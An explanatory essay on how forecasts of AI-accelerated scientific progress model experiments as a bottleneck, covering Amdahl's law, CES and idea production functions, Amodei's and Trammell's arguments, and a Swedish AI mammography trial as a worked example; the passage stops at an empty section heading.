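# How forecasts of AI-accelerated science treat experiments

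## What a speedup forecast has to assume about experiments

Forecasts of AI-accelerated science estimate how many times faster research would go if AI systems did most of the thinking. Some forecasters expect ten years of progress in each calendar year, and others expect a hundred. According to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in December 2026 that one year of research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress. He named computing power and institutions as the limits, and said that a drug candidate found within weeks would still face trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval.

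Much of the disagreement comes from steps like those trials. Research consists of having ideas and testing them, and testing usually takes an experiment, such as a training run on computer chips, a test on a batch of cells or a trial with patients. AI supplies cognitive labour, the thinking work. Every forecaster has to make an assumption, openly or not, about whether AI also brings more experiments or faster ones. The experimental bottleneck is the limit that experiments set on research speed, however much thinking is available.

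### Four claims that share a name

A speedup is how many times faster some kind of progress goes than it would without AI. Writers often don't say which kind they mean, which makes four different claims hard to tell apart.

"Ten times faster" may describe the rate of progress at one moment or the total progress over a period. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use the second sense in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where a century of progress in a decade means a hundred years of technological progress, at the past century's pace, arriving within ten years. The total can reach that level even if the rate rises only briefly. One year at a hundred times today's rate, followed by nine years at today's rate, makes 109 years of progress in ten.

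Some of the largest forecast speedups are for AI software alone. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines its multiplier as the number of weeks of progress without AI help that would equal one week with it, with computing power held fixed. Progress here means better algorithms, which get more capable AI out of the same chips. The multiplier reaches 250 for an AI vastly better than the best human AI researcher. This does not mean science as a whole would speed up 250-fold, because some experiments, such as a study of ageing in mice, would take as long as before. Definitions of speedup also differ within AI research. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defined a threefold speedup as making a past year's worth of AI progress every four months, and it included progress from greater spending on computing as well as from better algorithms.

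A calculation by Kwa (2026), of METR, illustrates how much a speedup estimate can shrink as it covers more of the research process. The AI company Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with the other half, and estimated that each researcher got 2.8 times as much done (the square root of eight). But AI research also depends on computing power, which coding tools do not increase. Using a rule of thumb to account for this, Kwa estimated that Anthropic's AI research as a whole sped up by a factor of about 1.8. All three figures describe the same company in the same quarter, and the eightfold increase is an unreliable measure of useful code because developers with AI tools tend to write more lines for the same job.

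Faster economic growth is also distinct from faster science. Firms may take decades to put a discovery to use and raise output, and AI could raise output by doing office work without any discovery. Growth economists nonetheless connect science and output through total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, and use its growth to measure technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse do the same in their calculations. They take 1.25% a year as the ordinary rate, so a tenfold speedup of technological progress means productivity growth of 12.5% a year.

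### What an experiment costs

An experiment takes computing power, equipment, materials, manual labor and time. More money can provide the first four and save some of the time. A laboratory with a bigger budget can order a second microscope, hire technicians and rent chips, though suppliers take months to deliver and technicians have to learn the trade. It can also test a thousand compounds at once instead of one after another. But more money can't shorten serial time, which is the time taken by steps that must wait for earlier steps. A cancer trial that measures how many patients are alive after five years takes five years, whether it has a hundred patients or ten thousand. Getting a result sooner would require a different trial, one that looks for an earlier sign that the drug works.

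Some serial time comes from rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US drug regulator has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and that it held a key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. A larger research budget would not have shortened that wait, but a change in the rules might have.

How much experiments limit a speedup depends on where they take place. Computational experiments run on chips. In the typical month at an AI company that Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch, most of the computing power goes into one big training run. Teams divide up the rest, and each team does one small training run a week, with miniature runs in between to catch bugs. Some of this work has to happen in sequence, since next week's run depends on this week's result. But the waits last hours or days, and more chips allow more runs and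 often faster ones.

A physical experiment happens in a laboratory, clinic or factory, and its pace depends on the cells, crystals or patients involved. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where checking an answer costs almost nothing and can often be done as soon as the answer exists. In biomedicine each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. A test that settles only part of a question has to be followed by another, so weak experiments add serial time even when each one is short.

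More than 600 scientists surveyed by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) in *AI in Science* said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week and reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The hours are the scientists' own estimates, and most of the survey's authors work for Google, which sells AI tools. Still, one would expect such a backlog if AI sped up thinking but not testing.

### Amdahl's law

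The arithmetic for how a step that cannot be shortened limits overall speedup comes from computer engineering. In 1967 Amdahl, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, argued that running many processors in parallel would not make computers arbitrarily fast. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary use were housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence. Special design might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size, and the remaining housekeeping would limit the whole machine to five to seven times the sequential speed.

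Let r be the unaccelerated share, the part of today's research time that AI leaves as slow as before, and let everything else go N times faster. Then

speedup = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/N)

and as N grows without limit the speedup approaches 1/r.

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, ten of which are spent waiting for cell cultures to grow. If AI does the other ninety weeks' work ten times faster, the project takes 19 weeks, a speedup of 5.3. If AI does that work a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 weeks, a speedup of 9.2. Even if the work took no time, the ten-week wait would limit the speedup to tenfold. A hundredfold speedup would require a wait of no more than one week. With a one-week wait, the other 99 weeks' work would have to take no time; if AI did it a hundred times faster, the speedup would be only about 50. Anyone who forecasts a hundredfold speedup for a whole field therefore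 has to assume that AI can remove at least 99% of the time in today's projects, or that the projects will change.

People who accept the formula still argue over what belongs in r. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post about AI research, imagines 200 activities, including ten where AI gives little help. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can speed up a hundredfold at most. A commenter replied that an AI as good as the best humans at those ten activities, and thirty times faster, would speed them up thirtyfold too. The reply seems right about thinking, but r still includes whatever faster thinking does not speed up. The commenter granted that in AI research, the computing power for experiments could be a very important limit of this kind.

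Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, raised a different objection. At Sandia National Laboratories, three programs with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8% achieved speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on 1,024 processors, where Amdahl's formula allows roughly 110 to 200. The engineers had run a bigger problem in about the same time, rather than the old problem faster, and the serial part had not grown with it. Similarly, if thinking took little time and effort, a laboratory might get far more out of each experiment and take up questions that need much theory and few tests. Total output could then rise by more than 1/r. A patient waiting for one particular drug would still get it no sooner, so Gustafson's figure suits forecasts of total progress, but Amdahl's is the better fit for a given result.

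### The idea production function

Amdahl's law takes a project as given and leaves out whether the next one will be harder. Growth economists put that in with an idea production function, an equation for how research effort turns into progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace the usual form to the economist Charles Jones. With A for the level of technology, S for research effort and k for a constant, it reads

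growth rate of A = k × S^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ represents "stepping on toes". It is usually below one because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the progress. The exponent β represents "fishing out". Researchers find the easy ideas first, so the higher A already is, the more effort it takes to raise A by another one percent.

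Fishing out has a substantial effect. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth it produced had stayed level or fallen. Research productivity, or growth per unit of effort, had therefore dropped by a factor of 41. Doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

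With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, the values MacAskill and Moorhouse adopt, a hundredfold increase in effort makes progress only about 30 times faster at that moment. Reaching a tenfold rate takes 21.5 times the effort. Holding that rate for a decade, to make a century's worth of progress, takes more because faster progress uses up easy ideas faster. Effort then has to keep growing by 40% a year instead of 4%, reaching about 620 times its original level by the end of the decade.

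Experiments enter these forecasts through the choice of S, the measure of research effort. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wages of skilled workers and call the result the effective number of researchers. That spending paid for benches, mice and telescopes as well as salaries. If AI adds more thinking but no more equipment, S will not have grown in the way it did in the data, and an exponent fitted to the past may predict too large a speedup. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the whole economy, the input to software research is dollars per year. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), it is experiment compute, the computing power used for experiments in AI research, so extra AI researchers would change nothing in that equation unless this computing power also grew. The data are seldom enough to choose between such measures. Erdil and colleagues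 warn that counting only researchers may miss the contribution of computing power for experiments, and that often no measure of effort improves the fit.

### Two inputs and a ceiling

A forecaster who wants thinking and experiments as separate inputs needs a rule for how far one can replace the other. The common choice is the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). With K for experiments, or the computing power that pays for them, L for cognitive labour, and Y for the speed of research,

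Y = [α K^θ + (1 − α) L^θ]^(1/θ)

Here α is the weight on experiments, between zero and one, and θ is the bottleneck parameter. Set K and L to 1 today, so that Y is 1 as well. Now hold K fixed and let L grow without limit. If θ is below zero, L^θ shrinks towards nothing: at θ = −0.2 it is 0.25 for a thousandfold increase in L and 0.06 for a millionfold one. Only α remains inside the brackets, and Y approaches

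ceiling = α^(1/θ)

With α at one half and θ at −0.2, the ceiling is 2 to the fifth power, or 32. With θ at −0.4 it is about 6. At θ = 0 the function becomes Cobb–Douglas, in which the inputs multiply, and there is no ceiling. Kwa's rule of thumb was of this kind. The table gives the speedup for several values of θ, with α at one half and experiments fixed.

| θ | 100 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
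|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a hundred times the thinking, θ = 0 and θ = −0.2 give speedups less than a factor of two apart, but at a million times they differ by a factor of 40. Early experience with AI in research will therefore do little to show which value is right. Existing estimates do not help much either. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), economists' estimates of θ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speedup to between about 2 and about 100 times. These estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold.

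The weight α deserves more attention than it gets. Forethought, a research organisation, sets it at one half throughout and calls it the less important parameter. Yet at θ = −0.2, raising α from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 411 to 6. The ceiling is also proportional to K, so an AI that found a way to run twice as many equally useful experiments on the same chips would double the ceiling.

Amdahl's law is a special case of the CES function. At θ = −1 the function becomes 1/(α + (1 − α)/L), which is Amdahl's formula with α in place of r. A forecaster who picks a θ between −1 and 0 assumes that thinking can replace some of the experiments, and the closer θ is to zero, the more it can replace.

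Forecasters represent experiments in four main ways. Some treat an experiment as waiting time that no amount of intelligence can shorten. Economists who divide research into tasks treat experiments as tasks that AI doesn't do, so people still have to provide the work or machinery. Builders of takeoff models, which simulate AI improving AI, assume that more compute allows more experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, for example, has cognitive labour and compute for experiments as its two inputs, and holds the compute constant. Some forecasters, including MacAskill and Moorhouse, treat experiments as a constraint that loosens as AI designs better experiments, simulates others and eventually runs the rest with robots.

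## Experiments as waiting time: lab leaders' essays and the limits of parallel work

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei forecast that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of its arrival. Amodei is a former biologist who runs Anthropic, so he knows laboratory work at first hand and also sells the technology. Powerful AI, as he defines it, is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment and people through a computer. Millions of copies would run at once, each reading and acting 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

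A million copies of an AI model running at ten times human speed could do as much thinking as ten million excellent scientists. Yet Amodei expects biology to progress only about ten times faster. He explains the difference mainly by the time experiments take.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much more a factory would produce with one more worker or machine. Amodei asks the same about intelligence, and calls the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory short of something other than intelligence may gain little from more or better thinking. Jones (2025) has since formalized the idea in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*.

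Amodei lists five things that could limit progress. First, the outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last. Second, data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Third, some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors compound so quickly that a huge increase in computing power extends forecasts only slightly. Fourth, people impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Fifth, physical laws set limits, such as the minimum energy that a computation needs.

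Amodei treats only the physical laws as absolute. He thinks that, over time, intelligence increasingly "routes around" the other four limits. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they once needed live animals to learn, build a bigger particle accelerator, or improve the science until trials are cheaper or less necessary. A project that starts five years from now may therefore avoid a wait that current projects cannot. The forecast depends on how soon researchers find these workarounds, and Amodei gives no separate estimate for any of them.

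He rejects both the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that data and social obstacles already hold technology back so much that more intelligence would add very little.

### From a few discoveries to a century of progress

Many biologists have doubted that AI can help them much, because it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei replies that powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments, carrying them out through robots or by instructing people, and inventing new ways to measure things.

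The new methods matter most to his forecast. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing or a way to make neurons fire with light. He thinks these few discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress, and that AI could increase their rate at least tenfold. Progress in the rest of biology and medicine would mostly follow from them.

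He gives several reasons to think that a shortage of talent limits these discoveries more than laboratory time does. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than a long search. Many discoveries came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects were often small and unfashionable. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

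Some of this evidence can be read another way. Scientists who succeed once get bigger laboratories and better students, which helps them succeed again. A 25-year gap can be blamed on researchers' thinking only if they already had the facts they needed, and some of those facts may have come from experiments during the 25 years. Amodei doesn't separate the time when researchers lacked the evidence from the time when they overlooked it. If necessary experiments took up half of the gap, perfect thinking would have brought CRISPR editing twice as fast.

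By Amdahl's law, the forecast tenfold speedup requires AI to remove at least 90% of the time a project takes today. Duraisamy (2025) applies the same law to science in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole goes only about 1.65 times as fast. Duraisamy's 40% is an example, not a measurement, and Amodei, who calls his own figure a guess, has no measurement to support the 90% either.

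### Why tenfold and not a hundredfold

Amodei is very sceptical that a hundred years of biological progress could arrive in one year, because too many things would have to work the first time, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and expensive laboratories. But he is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, which he grants may sound absurd. Both would be speedups of at least a hundredfold in biology. He doubts that results could start arriving within a year, but he leaves open how many could arrive once they start.

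He describes the limit as a constant delay. Experiments and hardware take a certain time, and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they could not have deduced, but many of these sequences can run side by side. Suppose the shortest route from an idea to an established result takes three years, and AI starts enough projects that 140 years' worth of progress arrives every year after that. After ten years, 980 years' worth of progress has arrived, all of it in the last seven.

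The example works only if later results do not have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose instead that a century of progress includes ten discoveries that must be made in order, each requiring six months of experiments. That century of progress would take at least five years, and ten such centuries in sequence would take at least fifty. A thousand years of progress in ten years is therefore possible only if most discoveries are independent, as Amodei believes. But some of his own examples depend on others. A biologist has to know a gene's sequence before directing CRISPR to cut it, so sequencing had to come first.

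### Clinical trials

Medical treatments also have to go through trials in people, which adds to the wait. Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows trials down but blames much of their length on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a very large study to tell whether it does more good than harm. Drugs that work well go through faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He expects AI to find drugs with large effects, which could go from start to finish in about a year. That would leave time for a few attempts at each disease in a decade.

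The statistics support part of this. By the standard formula for survival trials, a trial must record about 630 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth, but only about 65 if the drug halves the death rate. A trial of the stronger drug can therefore recruit fewer patients or stop sooner. But researchers still have to wait for the 65 deaths, which may take years in a slow disease. Covid was so common in 2020 that vaccine trials could count enough infections within months. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease in healthy sixty-year-olds could not finish that fast, however well the drug worked.

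Amodei comes close to conceding this about ageing. He lists doubling the human lifespan, to about 150 years, among the things AI might achieve in the period, but he adds in a footnote that nobody may know by then whether it has happened. Faster progress would need reliable biomarkers of ageing, meaning measurements that show within months whether a treatment is slowing ageing.

Much of the forecast depends on the one-year estimate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline. At that pace, a drug that AI discovered on the first day would miss a five-year period altogether and reach patients late in a ten-year one, with no time left for a second attempt that built on the first.

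### What Amodei changed in 2026

Amodei's headline figures have hardly changed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still expected a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade, and repeated an earlier suggestion that economies might grow by 10–20% a year. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In 2024, he had expected his list of medical advances in 7 to 12 years if powerful AI came early. Both ranges run from roughly 2031 to 2036.

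His view of the obstacles has shifted more. In 2024 he mentioned better laboratory models and simulations as another reason for optimism about trials. By June 2026 he thought AI simulation or analysis might soon replace many slow and expensive steps in drug testing, and he worried that regulators would keep requiring the old tests after the substitutes worked. He asked agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept the new methods.

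The methods he lists save different things. Software that predicts whether a drug is toxic could remove some animal studies, which later steps have to wait for. A synthetic control arm, a comparison group constructed from existing data, reduces the number of people to recruit but not the time for which doctors have to follow the treated patients. Surrogate endpoints shorten that time by using an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, in place of the outcome that matters. Amodei considers them particularly important for ageing and neurodegenerative diseases, where the outcomes take longest to appear.

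Amodei has also changed his mind about AI research. A footnote to his 2024 essay predicted that AI would probably help build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. His forecast for medicine did not change. These views are consistent because experiments in AI research run on chips, while most of the waiting he described in 2024 comes from experiments in cells, animals and patients.

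Sam Altman estimates 100 to 1,000 years of progress in one year, and Amodei doubts even the low end of that range. Altman named computing power and institutions as limits, but neither accounts for the months of work with cells and animals that must come before a trial. His estimate is easier to defend as a count of promising ideas, or for a field like mathematics where a proof needs no laboratory, than as a forecast of finished treatments. He had earlier made a narrower claim, with no number. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as writing in 2025 that perhaps nothing about advanced AI was as significant as its use for faster AI research.

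### One trial, month by month

A recent Swedish study gives an idea of how much of a trial consists of waiting. To test whether AI could help radiologists find breast cancer on screening mammograms, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), enrolment ran from April 2021 to December 2022, and the full results came out on 30 January 2026, about 57 months after the trial began.

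Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) needed the long follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* because they counted interval cancers. Screening does not detect these cancers, and doctors diagnose them before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled screening. A woman whose mammogram looked clear in December 2022 might have received such a diagnosis as late as December 2024.

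| Period | Length | What had to happen | Could better thinking have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 to December 2022 | 20 months | Enrolling and screening the women | Only by getting more clinics to take part |
| December 2022 to December 2024 | 24 months | Waiting for undetected cancers to appear | No, given what the trial measured |
| December 2024 to January 2026 | 13 months | Analysis, writing, review and publication | Mostly |

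If AI had eliminated the last 13 months, the trial would have taken 44 months and finished 1.3 times as fast. If all the women had also been screened at once, eliminating the enrolment period, the trial would still have taken 24 months, a speedup of about 2.4.

Some results came sooner. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that interim findings had already shown a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work. Researchers can count readings and detected cancers without waiting two years, but those counts do not show how many cancers the readers missed. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, percentages that researchers could calculate only after the missed cancers had come to light.

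After two years of follow-up, interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial could show that AI-supported reading was no worse than the usual method on this measure, but not that it was better. Finding out whether it saves lives would take even longer, because most women with breast cancer survive for many years.

### When more researchers stop helping

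Adding a million analysts would not have produced the two-year results any sooner. Trammell (2026) includes limits of this kind in a growth model in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell heads the economics team at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI.

He starts from a difference between making goods and having ideas. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least make twice as much of the same product, but if two research teams do the same work, the second result is worth almost nothing. More researchers therefore help only as far as somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks, have people do them at the same time and combine the results.

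The usual idea production function accounts for some duplication of research through an exponent λ below one, but it does not limit the speed of progress. With λ at 0.75, ten thousand times the research effort immediately makes progress a thousand times faster. Trammell finds that implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

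Trammell calls such tools and methods parallelization technology. The effective research input is whichever is smaller: the raw effort or the amount of effort that the technology can put to use. With S for the raw effort and P for the parallelization technology, the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = k × min(S, P)^λ × A^(−β)

Trammell takes the smaller of two inputs, as a CES function does when θ falls towards minus infinity, so raw effort cannot replace any of the missing P. At any one moment, this limit is stricter than those in the previous section. But P can grow as technology improves, so the forecast depends on how fast it grows.

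Trammell distinguishes three cases. If P grows at least as fast as research effort, the conventional model's results stand. If P grows more slowly than effort but faster than is needed to keep progress exponential, progress accelerates more slowly. If P grows just fast enough to keep progress exponential, automating research may raise the growth rate once but will not keep raising it.

As an illustration with invented values, suppose AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips stays fixed. With better software, the same chips can run more AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A, the quality of the software. Suppose also that P rises as A^m, λ is 0.8, β is 0.4, and A initially doubles about every eight months.

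| How fast P grows | Time until the software is 1,000 times better | Growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as effort (m = 1) | 2.3 years | Keeps rising |
| More slowly (m = 0.75) | 3.7 years | Keeps rising, but more gently |
| Just fast enough (m = 0.5) | 6.9 years | Stays constant |

If m were below 0.5, progress would slow. Past data provide little evidence about which row is right. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, in which case P had no effect on the growth economists measured. He concludes that the historical record can rule out an explosion but can no longer establish that one would happen. His model produces no explosion on fixed inputs if AI software has improved more slowly than the effort behind it has grown, but if software has improved faster, the outcome still depends on P.

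AI research runs into two limits on parallel work. The first is serial depth. A training run is a long series of calculations, many of which start from the result of an earlier one. More chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips. A company also can't avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once. A model with ten trillion parameters, each storing a single bit, could take 2^(10 trillion) forms. Light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure that could store them all with current technology.

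The second limit is coordination. A million AI researchers have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. Trammell expects them to do this better than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and records immediately. That could produce a large, one-time jump when AI takes over research. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, so a thousand of them are less useful than a thousand different scientists.

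The limit applies to the number of researchers, but AI could speed up research in other ways. Trammell mentions that AI researchers might develop better research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments. With better taste, a researcher might find the right experiment on the second try instead of the tenth, and so need fewer rounds.

### How parallel is AI research?

Trammell proposes testing how many AI researchers a problem can absorb by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task for the same length of time. His example is NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. At some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much larger the groups could get before this happens. The fixed period matters because improvements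 get harder to find as a project goes on, and a longer test would mix that effect with the effect of crowding.

The underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests a second test: checking whether past improvements to NanoGPT training each work without the others. If they do, researchers could have found them all at the same time. If most of them help only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order.

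Both tests would provide more evidence about coordination than about waiting. A group of agents training small models can fit many rounds of experiments into a week, while a biologist growing cells might manage one. Delaying each result by a day would make the first test more like laboratory work. The distinction between coordination and waiting matters if coordination turns out to be the easier problem. A LessWrong post about the paper predicts that AI systems with better memory and the ability to keep learning would probably solve coordination, which would leave the number of experiments that must be run one after another as the main limit.

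Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the waiting directly by modelling AI improvement as a loop. He calls the time for one pass the generation time. In one example, AI works on speeding up computer chips. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years the speed would be infinite. Ord proves that progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has a minimum, however short, progress can still be extremely fast but never becomes infinite.

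If each doubling in that example takes at least one month, chip speed doubles five times in just under four years and then once a month, or 4,096-fold a year. Monthly doubling is 24 times as fast as the original pace of one doubling every two years. So a minimum wait does not by itself favour a tenfold forecast over a hundredfold one. The limit on the speedup depends on how today's wait compares with the shortest possible one, and on how much researchers gain from each round.

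The shortest possible wait varies widely between fields. Ord puts it at seconds for redesigning the software around an AI model, months for improving the main training process, and decades for developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. He expects the fastest cycles of improvement to run out of gains soon unless the slower ones also advance, because each covers only a small part of what makes AI better.

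### Can the wait itself shrink?

In the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter objected that Amodei's essay assumed more physical limits than were likely to hold. If simulators, faster chips and early measurements can shorten the wait for experimental results, treating that wait as fixed will make the forecast of progress too low.

To weigh the objection, suppose a project takes eight rounds of experiments, each with three months of thinking and six months of waiting.

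| Change | Length of the project | Speedup of the project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 months | 1 |
| Thinking takes no time | 48 months | 1.5 |
| Better choices also halve the number of rounds | 24 months | 3 |
| Each wait also falls from six months to two | 8 months | 9 |

Faster thinking alone speeds up this project very little. A speedup close to tenfold also requires fewer rounds of experiments and shorter waits, which is roughly what Amodei expects. A hundredfold speedup would mean finishing the whole project in about three weeks. Amodei and Trammell both accept that waits can shrink, so they disagree with the critics about how quickly this can happen and in which fields.

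Faster chips are the clearest example of a way to speed up work that can't be done in parallel. They shorten every step of a training run, even when the steps must happen in sequence and adding more chips wouldn't help. But designing and manufacturing them involves slow physical steps, and they don't make cell cultures grow faster.

A simulator helps most where people already understand the system. Engineers know the mechanics of a production line well enough to test many changes on a computer. Nobody understands the human body that well, and the data that would improve a simulation of it come largely from the slow experiments the simulation is supposed to replace. Early simulators would therefore replace some rounds of testing before they could replace the final trial.

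Surrogate measurements shorten the longest waits, but researchers first have to show that the early sign predicts the later outcome. The most direct way is to measure both in the same people, which means waiting for the outcome anyway. A surrogate may therefore save no time on the first drug in a new class, though it could save years by the tenth. Even a well-tested surrogate can fail with a drug that works differently from the earlier ones.

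Researchers can avoid some of the wait for results by using old records. For example, they can run an AI on mammograms from ten years ago and check its answers against the cancers that doctors found later. That takes days and could have answered part of the Swedish trial's question, but it could not have shown how radiologists would act on the AI's advice or whether acting on it would help the women. Old records are less useful for testing a new drug, because nobody in them has taken it. Researchers could use them to choose a better candidate and a better early measurement, but would still have to give the drug to patients and wait.

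## Task-based economics: experiments as work AI leaves undone

A clinical trial takes work as well as time. Nurses give injections, technicians run scanners, and somebody has to pay for the drug, the building and the electricity. Economists who study automation call each piece of this work a task and ask which tasks machines can do and at what cost. In their models, an experiment is work that AI leaves undone, and a laboratory with more money can do more of it.

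Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, worked out this approach in the 2025 paper that formalised Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence". He considers a laboratory, company or institute with a fixed budget that wants to progress as fast as possible towards a goal, such as a drug for one kind of cancer. Researchers have to find the mutation behind the cancer, learn the shape and behaviour of the protein involved, look for a compound that blocks it, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. In the model, people can do every task and machines can do some. "Machines" include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. The laboratory uses a machine only for tasks where it gets more done per dollar than a person would.

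How much AI speeds up progress then depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and the bottleneck parameter θ. Jones combines the tasks with a CES function, which other forecasters use to combine just two inputs, thinking and experiments. His main examples set θ at −1, which makes the result a harmonic mean, an average that depends mostly on the smallest numbers. In *AI in Research & Development*, a seminar for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) gave the example of researchers who become infinitely good at half of their tasks and no better at the rest. The harmonic mean of one and infinity is two, so they make progress only twice as fast.

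### Better machines for the same tasks

Official statistics put wages at about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones sets the share for machines and other non-labour inputs at one third. He also assumes that machines do half of all research tasks. If machines do half the tasks for a third of the money, they get four times as much done per dollar as people when θ = −1.

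With these values, making machines 1% more productive speeds up progress by a third of a percent. The effect shrinks as machines improve, because the laboratory spends less of its budget on them. If machines became ten times as productive at their present tasks, progress would be 1.7 times as fast. It would be 2.0 times as fast if they became a hundred times as productive, and 2.25 times as fast if they became infinitely productive.

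The figure of 2.25 is the product of two gains of 1.5 each. At θ = −1 Amdahl's law applies, with shares of the budget in place of shares of time. Perfect machines remove a third of the total, so the research goes 1.5 times as fast. They also free a third of the budget, which the laboratory can spend on the human tasks. Those tasks then have 1.5 times their old funding and go 1.5 times as fast.

The same reasoning works for other values of θ. Let r again be the unaccelerated share, here the share of today's research spending that goes to tasks AI leaves as costly as before. The highest speedup is then

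ceiling = r^(1/θ) × 1/r

The first factor is the two-input ceiling, with r replacing α, the weight on experiments. The second factor comes from moving the freed money to the remaining tasks.

Much of the non-labour third pays for buildings, materials and laboratory instruments, which better thinking does not make more productive. If AI does only half of today's machine tasks, r is five sixths, and even infinitely good AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.44. An increase of about that size would still matter in the long run. Jones calculates that productivity growth of 2.6% a year instead of 1.8% would make living standards 50 times as high as today's after 150 years.

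### Taking over human tasks

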